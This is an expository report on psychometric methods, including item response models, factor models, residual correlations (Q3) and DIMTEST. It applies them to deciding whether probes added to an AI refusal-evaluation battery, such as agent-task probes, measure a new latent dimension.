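# Detecting new latent dimensions when probes are added to AI evaluation batteries

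## Batteries, trait scores and latent dimensions

Psychometricians, who study the statistics of mental and educational testing, have long tried to work out how many separate traits a test measures from a table of who passed which questions. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, began work on this problem in 1904 with schoolchildren's grades. Evaluators of AI models now face a similar problem. They give many models a fixed set of test items, called a battery, and summarise the results as a score on one trait, such as refusal of harmful requests. When they later add items and some scores change, they have to decide whether the new items measure the old trait, a second trait, or a quirk of the test.

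The statistical methods for this decision treat a score as an estimate of an unobserved property. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026), a Stanford textbook, starts from the premise that evaluation means inferring latent properties of a system from its observed responses. A latent dimension is an unobserved axis, estimated from test results, along which models differ. It is a statistical object and may not match the construct, which is the real attribute the evaluators meant to measure.

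In this report, a probe is one test item in a battery. Interpretability researchers use the same word for a classifier trained on a model's internal activations. "Model" on its own means the AI model being tested, while item response models and factor models are formulas that describe the test results.

### The response matrix

The analysis starts from a table called the response matrix. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, defines its rows as the systems under test, its columns as probes, and its entries as results. An entry can be a pass or a fail, a fraction such as the pass rate over several attempts, or a blank. These matrices tend to have few rows and many columns. In the lab's collection, MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, has 48 models and 12,257 probes, and WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, has 14 rows and 812 probes. Human test data, by contrast,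 usually have thousands of rows.

The meanings of a row and a pass depend on the kind of test. On agent tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools, a row is a model together with its scaffold, the software that runs the tools and handles errors. Part of any "ability" estimated from such a row is therefore due to the scaffold. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They scored a refusal as 1 on most of the harmful-request benchmarks, but scored an answer as 1 on a benchmark of benign requests that look harmful.

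Blanks in a score matrix are rarely accidental. The matrix for LiveCodeBench, a growing set of programming problems, is only 88.8% full because evaluators ran older models on the 713 or 880 problems that existed at the time and newer models on all 1,055. Any battery that grows will have the same gap unless someone runs the old models on the new probes.

An invented battery makes the rest easier to follow. Sixty models have taken an original scale of 40 single-turn refusal probes. Each probe sends one harmful request, and a refusal counts as a pass. The evaluators then add 12 probes that place the harmful request inside an agent task: the model is sorting an inbox, say, and one of the emails asks it to do something harmful with its tools. All 60 models run in the same scaffold, and none skips a probe, so the response matrix grows from 2,400 entries to 3,120. Three of its rows come out like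 this:

| Model | Original 40 probes | Added 12 probes | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 passed | 11 passed | 85% | 87% |
| B | 34 passed | 4 passed | 85% | 73% |
| C | 22 passed | 4 passed | 55% | 50% |

On the original scale A and B are level. On the full battery they are 14 points apart.

### Item response models

An item response model is a formula for the chance that a given model passes a given probe. The usual choice for pass/fail data is the two-parameter logistic model:

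P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's trait level, and each probe has two parameters. The difficulty b is the trait level at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination a is the steepness of the curve around that point. If a probe has b = 0 and a = 0.5, models at θ = 0.5 and θ = −0.5 have 56% and 44% chances of passing, so the probe hardly distinguishes them. If a = 2.5, the chances are 78% and 22%.

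The older Rasch model has the same form but uses a single discrimination for all probes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, proves that under the Rasch model a row's pass count holds all the row's information about θ. When discriminations differ, the count, and therefore a plain pass rate, is no longer enough, and the right summary weights each pass by its probe's discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the discriminations of safety probes varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and their tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks.

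Trait level has no natural unit, because one can stretch or shift θ, adjust a and b to match, and predict exactly the same results. *Item Response Theory*, a review by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), describes the usual remedy, which is to give θ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. So θ = 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the population that the tested models represent, and does not correspond to a fixed amount of safety.

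With more than one latent dimension, the formula becomes a weighted sum:

P = σ(d + a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Kθ_K)

The constant d replaces the difficulty b (with one dimension, d = −ab). Each a is the probe's loading on one dimension, or how strongly its results depend on that dimension. In the invented battery, θ₁ could be the refusal trait of the original scale and θ₂ whatever else the agent probes measure, with a₂ = 0 for the 40 original probes. Suppose A and B both have θ₁ = 1, but A has θ₂ = 1 and B has θ₂ = −1. On an agent probe with d = −0.5, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1.5, A has an 88% chance of passing and B has a 27% chance. These chances are close to the results in the table, and no one-dimensional formula can give two models at the same trait level different chances on the same probe.

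The weighted sum assumes that a high level on one dimension makes up for a low level on another. *An Assessment of Stout's Index of Essential Unidimensionality* (Hattie, Krakowski and colleagues, 1996) compares it with a "partially compensatory" form, which multiplies together a separate probability for each dimension. That form may suit agent probes better, because a model that fails to notice the harmful email will not refuse it, however strongly it is disposed to refuse. Most software still fits the weighted sum.

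Chen and colleagues point out that rotating the latent dimensions and the loadings together leaves the predicted results unchanged. A response matrix can therefore support the claim that two dimensions are necessary without determining their directions. Evaluators fix the directions by setting some loadings to zero in advance, based on the design of the test. Here, the zeros for the 40 original probes are enough, provided the evaluators also require the two dimensions to be uncorrelated.

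### Factor models and the product of loadings

When the columns hold continuous scores, for instance average pass rates on whole groups of probes, the counterpart is the factor model. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, derives its main consequence in a few lines. Rescale every score to mean 0 and variance 1. With one factor F, also of mean 0 and variance 1, the first two scores are

X₁ = w₁F + ε₁ and X₂ = w₂F + ε₂

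where w₁ and w₂ are loadings and the ε terms are noise, unrelated to F and to each other. Because of the rescaling, the correlation between the two scores is the average of their product:

E[X₁X₂] = w₁w₂E[F²] + w₁E[Fε₂] + w₂E[Fε₁] + E[ε₁ε₂] = w₁w₂

The last three terms are zero and E[F²] is 1, so the correlation equals the product of the two loadings. Scores with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 must correlate at 0.56. If the real correlation is 0.71, one factor leaves 0.15 unexplained. A second, uncorrelated factor adds the product of its own loadings, so second loadings of 0.5 and 0.3 would account for the remaining 0.15.

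One such gap proves nothing, since a different choice of w₁ and w₂ would close it. Testing whether one factor is enough requires more scores. Three scores have three correlations and three loadings, which leaves nothing to test, but seven scores have 21 correlations and only seven loadings, so one factor cannot reproduce most sets of correlations. Spearman worked with sets of four. If one factor is enough, any four scores satisfy r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₄r₃₂, where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second scores, and so on. The school grades he analysed fitted this fairly well once he had set music aside, and he concluded that a single general intelligence must exist. Shalizi calls that inference fallacious because the equations can hold without a single factor. Correlations from larger batteries of intelligence tests later departed from these equations by more than sampling error could explain,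 and psychologists moved to several factors.

Factor models and item response models are closely related. Each pass or fail can be treated as the result of a hidden continuous score, with a pass whenever the score is above zero. Chen and colleagues show that if the hidden scores follow a factor model with normally distributed noise, the passes and fails follow an item response model with a normal curve in place of σ. The product rule holds for the hidden scores, but not exactly for correlations between raw passes and fails.

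### Local independence

Both families assume local independence, which means that results on different probes are independent among models with the same trait level. The probability of any set of results is then the product of the separate probabilities. Hattie and colleagues quote Lord and Novick's classic 1968 statement of this condition, that once the trait value is known, "nothing further can be learned" about a person that would help to explain the performance.

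Suppose that, among models at one trait level on the original scale, 60% pass one added probe and 60% pass another. If the trait is all that matters, 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, should pass both. Now suppose half of these models had safety training that covered agent tasks and have a 90% chance of passing each probe, while the other half have a 30% chance. Each probe still has a 60% pass rate, but the share of models that pass both is the average of 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and 9% (0.3 × 0.3), which is 45%. Passing one agent probe now helps to predict passing the other, even though all these models have the same refusal score. Within each half, the surplus disappears because the share that passes both is the product of the two pass rates.

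The dimensionality of a battery is the smallest number of traits that makes the results independent once all of them are held fixed. One dimension is not enough if no single trait does this. Stout, Habing and colleagues, in *Conditional Covariance-Based Nonparametric Multidimensionality Assessment* (1996), also require that the chance of a pass rise with each trait. Without this requirement, any battery would be one-dimensional, because a contrived variable could give every possible row of results its own value.

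Full independence is a strict requirement because it covers every combination of probes. In practice, analysts check pairs of probes for residual correlation, the correlation that remains after accounting for the fitted trait. These correlations are never exactly zero in real data. William Stout's "essential" unidimensionality is weaker, requiring only that the residual covariances be small on average across all pairs.

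Language models can violate local independence even though they carry no memory from one probe to the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that any factor two probes share beyond the fitted trait will link their results, with or without memory. The factor can be as ordinary as a common reading passage or prompt template, both of which Stanford AIMS Lab lists among the causes of violations. A violation shows that the probes share such a factor but doesn't identify it.

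### Dimensions depend on the models sampled

Everything above depends on differences between rows. If all 60 models refuse a certain request, the column for that request is constant, so it has no correlation with anything and cannot contribute to any dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped such items before fitting, along with items that had no usable responses, which reduced the total from 5,255 items to 5,067. The constant items may well have tested something important, but they held no information about how these particular models differ.

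Whether a whole trait appears as a separate dimension also depends on which models are tested. If all 60 models had received the same agent-safety training, the split in the last example would not exist, and the 12 added probes might seem to measure the same thing as the original scale. Adding ten models from a developer that trains differently could then make a second dimension appear, even though the probes and the first 60 models stayed the same. Stanford AIMS Lab says that when a battery fails a strict test of whether it measures a single quantity, the result applies only to the items and models tested, and the battery may pass with another population of models.

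A latent dimension describes how models differ from one another, not the inside of any one model. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), argue that the standard measurement models explain differences between subjects but almost nothing about how any one subject produces an answer. Part of their argument concerns the meaning of "chance" in the formula. It could mean the chance that one model passes a probe if asked repeatedly, or the share of passes among all models at the same trait level, each of which always passes or always fails. Researchers cannot test the first reading on people, who remember the question, but they can test it on a language model by sampling many responses to the same probe. Many datasets lack these repeated samples. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, took one response per probe at temperature zero, which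 removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The second reading is the natural one for such data, and finding two dimensions among 60 models is not evidence of two mechanisms within any of them.

### Rival explanations of a changed score

Models A and B tied at 34 passes out of 40, but A passed 11 of the 12 agent probes and B passed only 4. Noise could explain this difference. With 12 probes and a true pass rate near one half, the standard error of an observed pass rate is about 14 percentage points, so gaps of 20 points between identical models are common. The gap between A and B is 58 points, or roughly three standard errors of a difference, which would be surprising for a pair picked in advance. But 60 models make 1,770 pairs, and an evaluator who searches them for a large gap will probably find one. Model C's small drop is even easier to explain, because its score would fall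 this way if the added probes measured the old trait and were somewhat harder.

The second possibility is that there is a new dimension, meaning that models differ in how they treat harmful requests met in the middle of a task, beyond any differences in how they treat the same requests in a chat window. B's failures would then be part of a pattern. Other models that tie on the original scale would also differ from each other, and those differences would be consistent across the 12 probes.

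An artifact can produce that consistent pattern too. All 12 added probes share a scaffold, a tool format and a scorer. If B silently stops work when it meets the harmful email, and the scorer looks for an explicit refusal, B fails all the probes of this kind for a reason unrelated to safety. The sample of models can also produce the pattern, for instance if a third of the 60 are variants of one base model and share its habits. Local independence fails in these cases as it does with a real second trait, so a better fit with two dimensions cannot rule them out. The evaluators would have to change the scorer, the format or the set of models and see whether the second dimension still appears.

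## What a shifted trait estimate can and cannot show

Adding probes always moves a model's estimated trait level a little, because each new pass or fail adds some noise. Before looking for a cause, evaluators need to know how far the estimate would move if the added probes measured the same trait as the original scale.

### Test information

The answer depends on Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a set of results pins down the trait level θ. For one probe under the two-parameter logistic model, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, give it as

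I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the probe's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. Information peaks at a²/4, when P is 50%, and falls towards zero when the model is almost sure to pass or almost sure to fail.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026), a study of 65 language models, relies on two further facts. The information from independent probes adds up to the test information, I, and the variance of an unbiased estimate of θ is at least 1/I. With a few dozen probes of suitable difficulty, the variance of the standard maximum-likelihood estimate is close to that limit.

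Suppose the 40 original refusal probes provide a total information of 20 at some model's trait level. That is an average of 0.5 per probe, which requires discriminations of about 1.4 or more. The standard error of the model's trait estimate is then 1/√20, or 0.22. If the 12 agent probes add 8, the total rises to 28 and the standard error falls to 0.19.

### How far chance moves an estimate

Assume for now that the evaluators know every probe's difficulty and discrimination. A model then has one estimate from the original probes and another from the added probes alone. The estimate from the full battery is, to a good approximation, their average weighted by information:

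θ̂_full = (I_old θ̂_old + I_add θ̂_add) / (I_old + I_add)

Subtracting θ̂_old gives the shift:

θ̂_full − θ̂_old = [I_add / (I_old + I_add)] × (θ̂_add − θ̂_old)

Under local independence the two separate estimates have unrelated errors, so the variance of their difference is 1/I_old + 1/I_add. Multiplying by the square of the fraction in brackets and simplifying leaves

Var(shift) = 1/I_old − 1/(I_old + I_add)

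In the example, the variance of the shift is 1/20 − 1/28, or 0.0143, so the standard deviation is about 0.12. A shift of 0.30 in a model's trait estimate is about 2.5 standard deviations.

The old and new scores both use the same 40 results, so most of their error is shared and cancels when we subtract one from the other. Adding their variances, as if they were two separate measurements, gives a standard deviation of 0.29, which is too large and makes the same shift look negligible.

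Evaluators can also compare the estimate from the original 40 probes with the estimate from the 12 added probes. A shift of 0.30 corresponds to a gap of 1.05 between these two estimates (0.30 × 28/8). The standard deviation of the gap is √(1/20 + 1/8), or 0.42, so the result is again 2.5 standard deviations. The two calculations must agree because the shift is the gap times a constant. The gap is more useful to report because the size of the shift also depends on how many probes the evaluators added.

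The chance range differs from model to model. For a model with a 95% chance of passing each original probe, a probe with a discrimination of 1.4 provides information of only about 0.095, and all 40 provide 3.8. If the agent probes still add 8, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.42, so a move of 0.30 is unremarkable. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate how an item's informativeness depends on the model's ability, using HellaSwag, a benchmark of sentence completions. In their simulated training run, the most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end.

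Some software adds a small bias of its own. For example, Hofmann and colleagues use an estimator that pulls each model's estimate towards the population average, and the pull weakens as information grows. With a standard normal prior, a model whose true level is 2 will get an average estimate of about 1.90 when the information is 20 and 1.93 when it is 28. On a short battery whose information grows from 4 to 8, the average estimates are 1.60 and 1.78. Estimates for extreme models therefore move away from the population average even though the battery measures nothing new.

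### Testing all the models at once

A single model chosen in advance has about a 1% chance of shifting by at least 2.5 standard deviations through random variation alone. With 60 models, about three will pass the usual 1.96 threshold by chance, and the odds are roughly even that at least one will reach 2.5. Keeping the risk of any false alarm among the 60 at 5% requires a threshold of about 3.3 standard deviations, or a shift of 0.40.

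Evaluators can instead count the models that pass 1.96. Seven or more out of 60 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Health researchers use a similar count to check questionnaires, as in *Testing Rating Scale Unidimensionality Using the Principal Component Analysis (PCA)/t-Test Protocol*. They split the items into two sets, estimate each person's level from each set, and check whether the two estimates differ significantly for clearly more than 5% of people. They choose the split using patterns in the same data, which favours finding differences. Evaluators who extend a battery can avoid this bias by splitting the probes according to when they were added, which is fixed in advance.

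A sum of squares makes better use of the data than a count. It is computed by dividing each model's shift by its own standard deviation, squaring the result, and adding up all 60 squares. If there is one dimension and the probe parameters are right, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with 60 degrees of freedom, which averages 60 and exceeds 79 only 5% of the time. If the trait behind the added probes instead differs from the old trait by an amount that varies across models with a standard deviation of 0.3, few models would stand out individually, because the noise in each model's gap is larger, at 0.42. But the total would average about 91 and would exceed 79 about three times in four. The calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is doubtful when many of them are variants of the same base model.

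### Shifts that all models share

A large total can come from every model's estimate shifting in the same direction. If the agent probes are all 0.5 harder than their recorded difficulties, the estimates from those probes alone will be 0.5 too low for every model, and the full-battery estimates will fall by 0.14 (0.5 × 8/28). A fall of 0.14 is unsurprising for any single model, but the average over 60 models has a standard error of only 0.015, so an average fall of 0.14 is about nine standard errors.

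When all the models' trait estimates shift together, the models keep their order, so the shift points to where the added probes sit on the scale rather than to a second dimension. The agent probes may be harder, or all the models may be less inclined to refuse during agent tasks. The response matrix cannot separate these explanations, because a probe's difficulty is defined by how often models at a given level pass it. A general weakness in agent tasks would therefore show up as a change in difficulty, even though it could be the battery's most important safety finding.

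A common shift is often invisible, because software usually sets the zero point of the trait at the average of the fitted sample. If the evaluators refit the whole battery on the same 60 models, the average is zero before and after, whatever probes they add. A common shift shows only when they hold the scale fixed, for example by keeping the old parameters for the original probes and taking the new probes' difficulties from an earlier trial.

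To look for reordering, one can subtract the average gap from each model's gap and repeat the sum of squares on the remainders. If precision is similar across models, the total has 59 degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 78. This test works better on the gaps than on the shifts, because even a pure placement error produces slightly uneven shifts. The same error moves a model's full-battery score further when the added probes supply more of its information.

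The unit of the scale can be wrong as well as the zero point. If the recorded discriminations of the added probes are all too high by the same factor, the estimates from those probes bunch together without changing order. Psychometricians correct both faults by linking, which adjusts the mean and spread of one scale to match another. Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, point out that linking works best when the two scales measure the same mixture of traits, and that it is not designed to correct a difference in the mixture. Reordering that remains after linking is therefore the part of a shift that is relevant to detecting a new dimension. Sometimes only one group of models shifts, such as the newest generation, and the groups then need to be compared at the same trait level.

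### Errors in the probe parameters

None of these formulas allows for error in the difficulties and discriminations, which evaluators must estimate from a limited number of models. Hofmann and colleagues estimated theirs from 102 language models and then treated them as fixed when scoring new models. Chen and colleagues say that with this kind of scoring, a subset of items can stand in for the whole test, provided the item parameters are accurate.

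Suppose the evaluators calibrate a probe with a discrimination of 1.6 on 60 models whose levels are normally distributed around its difficulty. Even if they knew those levels exactly, the standard error of the estimated difficulty would be about 0.2. For the average error over 12 added probes, it would be about 0.056. This calibration error hardly matters for one model, whose gap already has a standard deviation of 0.42, but it matters a good deal for the average gap over a new set of 60 models. Noise in the models' results gives that average a standard error of 0.054, and calibration error raises it to 0.078. Testing 600 models would reduce the part from noise to 0.017 but leave the part from calibration at 0.056, because the same calibration errors would affect all 600 scores.

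Calibrating the old and new probes on different models is worse. Each calibration sets zero at the average of its own sample, and the averages of two random samples of 60 from one population typically differ by 0.18. All the added probes are then shifted by that amount. If the second sample contains newer models with a higher average, the shift is larger and more samples will not remove it. The two calibrations need some models or probes in common.

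Errors in discrimination affect models differently. For the probe just described, the standard error of the discrimination is about 0.43, or a quarter of its value. If a probe's discrimination is overestimated, the probe gets too much weight in every score, and the software overestimates the information it provides. The real spread of shifts is then wider than the formula predicts, and some of the reordering of models is due only to the excess weight.

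Because these errors interact, simulation gives the safest chance range. The evaluators fit a one-dimensional model to the full response matrix, use it to generate perhaps 1,000 artificial matrices of the same size, and run the complete analysis on each, including the estimation of probe parameters. The resulting shifts form a simulated null, the set of values a statistic takes when only one dimension exists. This null includes the effects of calibration error, ceilings and the pull towards the average, but it includes the effect of related models only if the evaluators build that in.

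### Why a new dimension may barely move scores

A real second dimension can also leave the scores almost unchanged. Ackerman and Ma explain this with a result Wang derived in the 1980s. A one-dimensional model fitted to two-dimensional results recovers a weighted blend of the two traits, known as the reference composite.

The weights come from the matrix of loadings, A, which has a row for each probe and a column for each dimension. If the traits are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the weights are the leading eigenvector of A′A, the direction in which the loadings are strongest overall. For correlated traits, L′A′AL replaces A′A, where L is the Cholesky factor (a kind of square root) of the traits' covariance matrix.

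Let the 40 original probes load (1, 0), so that they measure only the first trait. Let the 12 added probes load (0.6, 0.8). They are just as strong overall, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, but they point 53 degrees away from the original scale. The diagonal entries of A′A are 40 + 12 × 0.36 = 44.32 and 12 × 0.64 = 7.68, and the off-diagonal entry is 12 × 0.48 = 5.76. The angle φ between the blend and the original trait satisfies

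tan 2φ = 2 × 5.76 / (44.32 − 7.68) = 0.314

which gives about 9 degrees. With 40 added probes of the same kind, tan 2φ is 38.4/28.8, and the blend turns by about 27 degrees, halfway between the two sets.

A turn of 9 degrees changes the scores very little. The new score is 0.99θ₁ + 0.15θ₂. Models A and B from the earlier example both have θ₁ = 1, but A has θ₂ = 1 and B has θ₂ = −1. They are two standard deviations apart on the second trait, yet they score 1.14 and 0.84. Each score has moved by about 0.15, which is less than the standard error of 0.22 on an original score with information 20. On the 12 added probes alone, A would score 1.4 and B would score −0.2.

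| Probes used | Turn of the blend | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 original | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 original + 12 added | 9° | 1.14 | 0.84 |
| 40 original + 40 added | 27° | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| 12 added alone | 53° | 1.40 | −0.20 |

Refitting the battery helps hide the difference, because a one-dimensional fit keeps only the part of each loading that lies along the blend. The added probes' discriminations therefore drop from 1 to roughly 0.7, and their weight in the information by about half.

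That drop is a clue that the full battery is not one-dimensional. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) describes a check for student tests in which the researcher estimates item difficulties once from a subtest and once from the whole test. If the test is one-dimensional, the two sets of estimates should fall near a line with a slope of one. Here the original 40 probes would easily pass this check, because their loadings along the blend are still 0.99. The added 12 would fail it, because their difficulties would be about 1.4 times as spread out in the full battery as in a fit of those 12 alone.

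A second dimension can be faint in real data. Ackerman, Gierl and Walker (2003), in *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests*, analysed 6,000 Canadian ninth-graders' answers to a 35-question mathematics test. Two reviewers had judged that six of the questions also required spatial ability, and a significance test found these six distinct from the rest (p = 0.004). But the typical size of the residuals differed by less than 0.01 between one-dimensional and two-dimensional models. An index of the size of the departure from one dimension was 0.13, which counts as weak.

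The blend also depends on who takes the test. Ackerman and Ma give a two-item example with two groups. The first trait has twice the variance of the second in one group and half in the other. The items are identical, but the blend lies 29 degrees from the first axis in one group and 61 degrees in the other. The ranking of two test-takers can therefore reverse depending on which group's scale is used to score them. Likewise, if evaluators add models that vary widely in agent-safety training, the blend will turn towards agent safety even if the probes stay the same.

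The blend can also vary along the scale. In *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*, Liao, Bolt and Kim ran simulations with 10,000 test-takers in which 20 easy items measured one trait and 20 hard items measured a second. When the traits had a correlation of 0.7 and the difference in difficulty was large, the one-dimensional score weighted the first trait at about 0.62 and the second at 0.36 among low scorers, but at about 0.35 and 0.62 among high scorers. If agent probes are harder than chat probes, adding them could therefore reorder the safest models and leave the order of the rest nearly unchanged.

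In the extreme case, the added probes have nothing to do with the old trait. If the 12 probes load (0, 1), A′A has entries of 40 and 12 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the blend doesn't turn. The fit gives the added probes discriminations near zero, so the trait scores stay the same however much the models differ on the second trait. Evaluators might even delete the probes as faulty, since low discrimination is often a sign of a bad item. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, found that many of their low-discrimination items were mislabelled. A shift is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a new dimension. Unlike the results of 12 faulty probes, the results of these 12 correlate with one another, but a one-dimensional trait score contains almost no trace of that correlation.

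## Residual correlations among the added probes

Psychometricians look for correlation that a trait score misses by subtracting the fitted trait's prediction from each result and examining the residuals. They most often report Q3, a statistic Wendy Yen proposed in 1984.

### How Q3 works

The evaluators first fit a one-dimensional item response model to the response matrix, which gives every AI model a trait estimate and therefore a predicted chance of passing each probe. They then subtract the predicted chance from the actual result to get a residual. If models A and B both have a 70% predicted chance on an agent probe, and A passes while B fails, A's residual is 0.3 and B's is −0.7. Each probe has a column of 60 residuals, one per model, and Q3 for a pair of probes is the ordinary correlation between their two columns. If A keeps doing better than predicted on agent probes, B keeps doing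 worse, and other models are just as consistent, the agent probes' columns will correlate positively.

With no second dimension, one might expect Q3 to average zero. It is slightly negative, because each model's trait estimate comes from the same results that are under test. The fit chooses the trait level at which the predicted number of passes matches the actual number (exactly in the Rasch model, and with weights when discriminations differ), so a model's residuals roughly cancel. If J residuals with equal variance v always sum to zero, and each pair has covariance c, then

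0 = Jv + J(J − 1)c, so c/v = −1/(J − 1)

*Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes the same approximation from Yen in its check of local independence. The expected residual correlation is −0.02 for the full battery of 52 probes, which hardly matters, but −0.09 for a fit to 12 probes. Yen suggested adding 1/(J − 1) back, where J is the number of probes, according to *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items* in the manual for Winsteps, a program that fits Rasch models.

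### Cutoffs for a single pair

Many analysts flag any pair with a Q3 above 0.20. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, argue that this cutoff has little evidence behind it and ignores the size of the data set. They found published studies with cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.7. Q3 values in the chiropractic survey ranged from −0.37 to 0.26, and its analysts concluded that local independence held, which a cutoff of 0.20 would have ruled out.

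To address this, they simulated 10,000 one-dimensional data sets for each of 204 combinations of test length, sample size and other settings, and recorded the largest Q3 in each data set. The range produced by chance widened with more items and narrowed with more people. They also studied an adjusted statistic, the largest Q3 minus the average Q3, which depended less on test length. A value of 0.2 above the average was a reasonable sign of dependence in their simulations, which covered only 10 to 20 items and 200 to 1,000 people.

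In one example, teachers rated 566 Danish schoolchildren on a nine-item hyperactivity scale. The average residual correlation (Q3) between items was −0.12, close to the −0.125 expected for nine items. The largest was 0.34, between "Blurts out answers" and "Difficulty awaiting turn". In data simulated from the fitted one-dimensional model, the largest Q3 exceeded 0.19 only 5% of the time and 0.24 only 1% of the time, so 0.34 is well above what chance would normally produce. For a pair named in advance, the 5% cutoff was only 0.05 to 0.07, because it doesn't have to allow for picking the largest of 36 values.

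With only 60 models, compared with 566 children, the correlation between two unrelated probes has a standard error of about 0.13. The 12 agent probes form 66 pairs, and about four of their correlations would exceed 0.20 by chance. The largest would have to reach roughly 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level.

With thousands of rows, the same cutoff is too lenient. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* used |Q3| > 0.20 on the answers of 3,205 astronomy students, where the standard error is about 0.02. In the final version of the test, items 1 and 15 pass with a Q3 of 0.19, even though this is more than ten standard errors above the value expected for a test of that length. Both items concern the mistaken belief that more energetic light travels faster.

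### Many weak correlations

A dimension shared by all the added probes raises all the correlations among them, even if none is large enough to stand out. The effect is easiest to calculate for continuous scores, where the product rule for loadings applies. Suppose each added probe loads 0.6 on the old trait and 0.4 on a new, unrelated one. Two such probes correlate at 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Removing the old trait reduces their covariance by 0.36, to 0.16, and each probe's variance from 1 to 0.64. The residual correlation is therefore 0.16/0.64, or 0.25.

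With 60 models, the standard error of a residual correlation for one pair is about 0.13, so a correlation of 0.25 is 1.9 standard errors from zero. This is weak evidence, particularly as there are 66 pairs to choose from. The average over all 66 is much more precise. When the residuals are unrelated, the sample correlations of different pairs are also unrelated, so the standard error of the average is 0.13/√66, or 0.016. An average of 0.25 is therefore more than 15 standard errors from zero.

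If the second dimension exists, the standard error of the average is about 0.045, not 0.016, because the 66 correlations depend on the same 60 positions along that dimension and so rise and fall together from one sample of models to another. A 95% interval around 0.25 then runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.34. It would be clear that a shared factor exists, but its strength would remain uncertain.

Scoring probes only as pass or fail weakens the correlation between them. If the hidden scores behind two probes have a residual correlation of 0.25, the pass/fail results correlate at about 0.16 among models with a 50% chance of passing each probe, and at about 0.10 among models with a 90% chance. With 60 independently built models, an average of 0.10 would still be six standard errors from zero.

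### Refitting the trait hides part of the signal

The 0.25 assumes that the old trait stays where the original scale put it. If the evaluators refit a single trait to the whole battery, it turns towards the added probes and absorbs some of what they share. Let the 40 original probes load 0.6 on the old trait and zero on the new one. A least-squares fit of one factor to all 52 probes gives the added ones a loading of about 0.65 instead of 0.60, and their residual correlation falls to 0.16. More added probes make this worse:

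| Probes used to fit the trait | Residual correlation between two added probes |
|---|---|
| 40 original | 0.25 |
| 40 original + 12 added | 0.16 |
| 40 original + 40 added | 0.06 |
| 12 added alone | 0 |

The last row is zero because a single factor with loadings of 0.72 reproduces every correlation of 0.52 exactly. So a set of probes can look perfectly one-dimensional on its own while measuring a different blend from the original scale.

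In the third row, the residual correlations are about 0.06 within each set of 40 and −0.06 between the sets. No pair is near 0.20, and the average over all pairs is close to zero, even though half the battery measures a second trait. The evidence of that trait is the pattern of signs, which becomes visible only when the evaluators sort the probes by set.

Q3 also has a leave-pair-out version, which keeps the tested probes out of the trait estimate. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, used it on rubrics, which are lists of criteria an AI judge uses to mark a response as passing or failing. Their data had 48 responses to one prompt as rows and the criteria as columns. For each pair of criteria, they estimated a response's quality from all the other criteria and then correlated the pair's residuals. This removes the negative bias, because neither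 criterion affects the estimate it is compared with.

Leave-pair-out Q3 has a positive bias because error in the quality estimate enters both residuals. A positive average can therefore look like dependence even when the data are locally independent. On one of their four data sets, Yazdani and colleagues found an average of 0.068. When they simulated locally independent data from the fitted model and repeated the whole analysis, the average was 0.108. The observed average was below the simulated one on all four data sets.

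For an extended battery, the evaluators should leave out the whole added set when estimating the trait. If they leave out only a pair, the other ten agent probes still shift the estimated trait towards what the added probes measure. They estimate each model's trait level from the 40 original probes, hold it fixed, and fit the difficulty and discrimination of each added probe separately. In the continuous example, the added probes then have an average residual correlation of 0.27 when there is a second dimension, and 0.02 when there is not, because of error in the trait estimates. With only five original probes, that error would raise the correlation without a second dimension to 0.13. The evaluators can find the right baseline for a scale of any length by simulating data with no second dimension and applying the same steps.

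### DIMTEST

An analyst can make the same comparison without fitting an item response model, by matching models on their original-scale scores and checking whether the added probes still covary. DIMTEST, which William Stout introduced in *A nonparametric approach for assessing latent trait unidimensionality* (1987), uses this idea. *Refinements of Stout's Procedure for Assessing Latent Trait Unidimensionality* (Nandakumar and Stout, 1992) describes DIMTEST for a test of N items, which the analyst divides into three subtests.

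AT1, the assessment subtest, has M items that seem to measure the same thing and to differ as much as possible from the rest. Expert judgement or factor analysis can be used to choose them, and a sensible size for AT1 is up to a quarter of the test. AT2 has another M items, matched to AT1 in difficulty. The remaining N − 2M items form the partitioning subtest, PT, and examinees with similar PT scores go into the same group.

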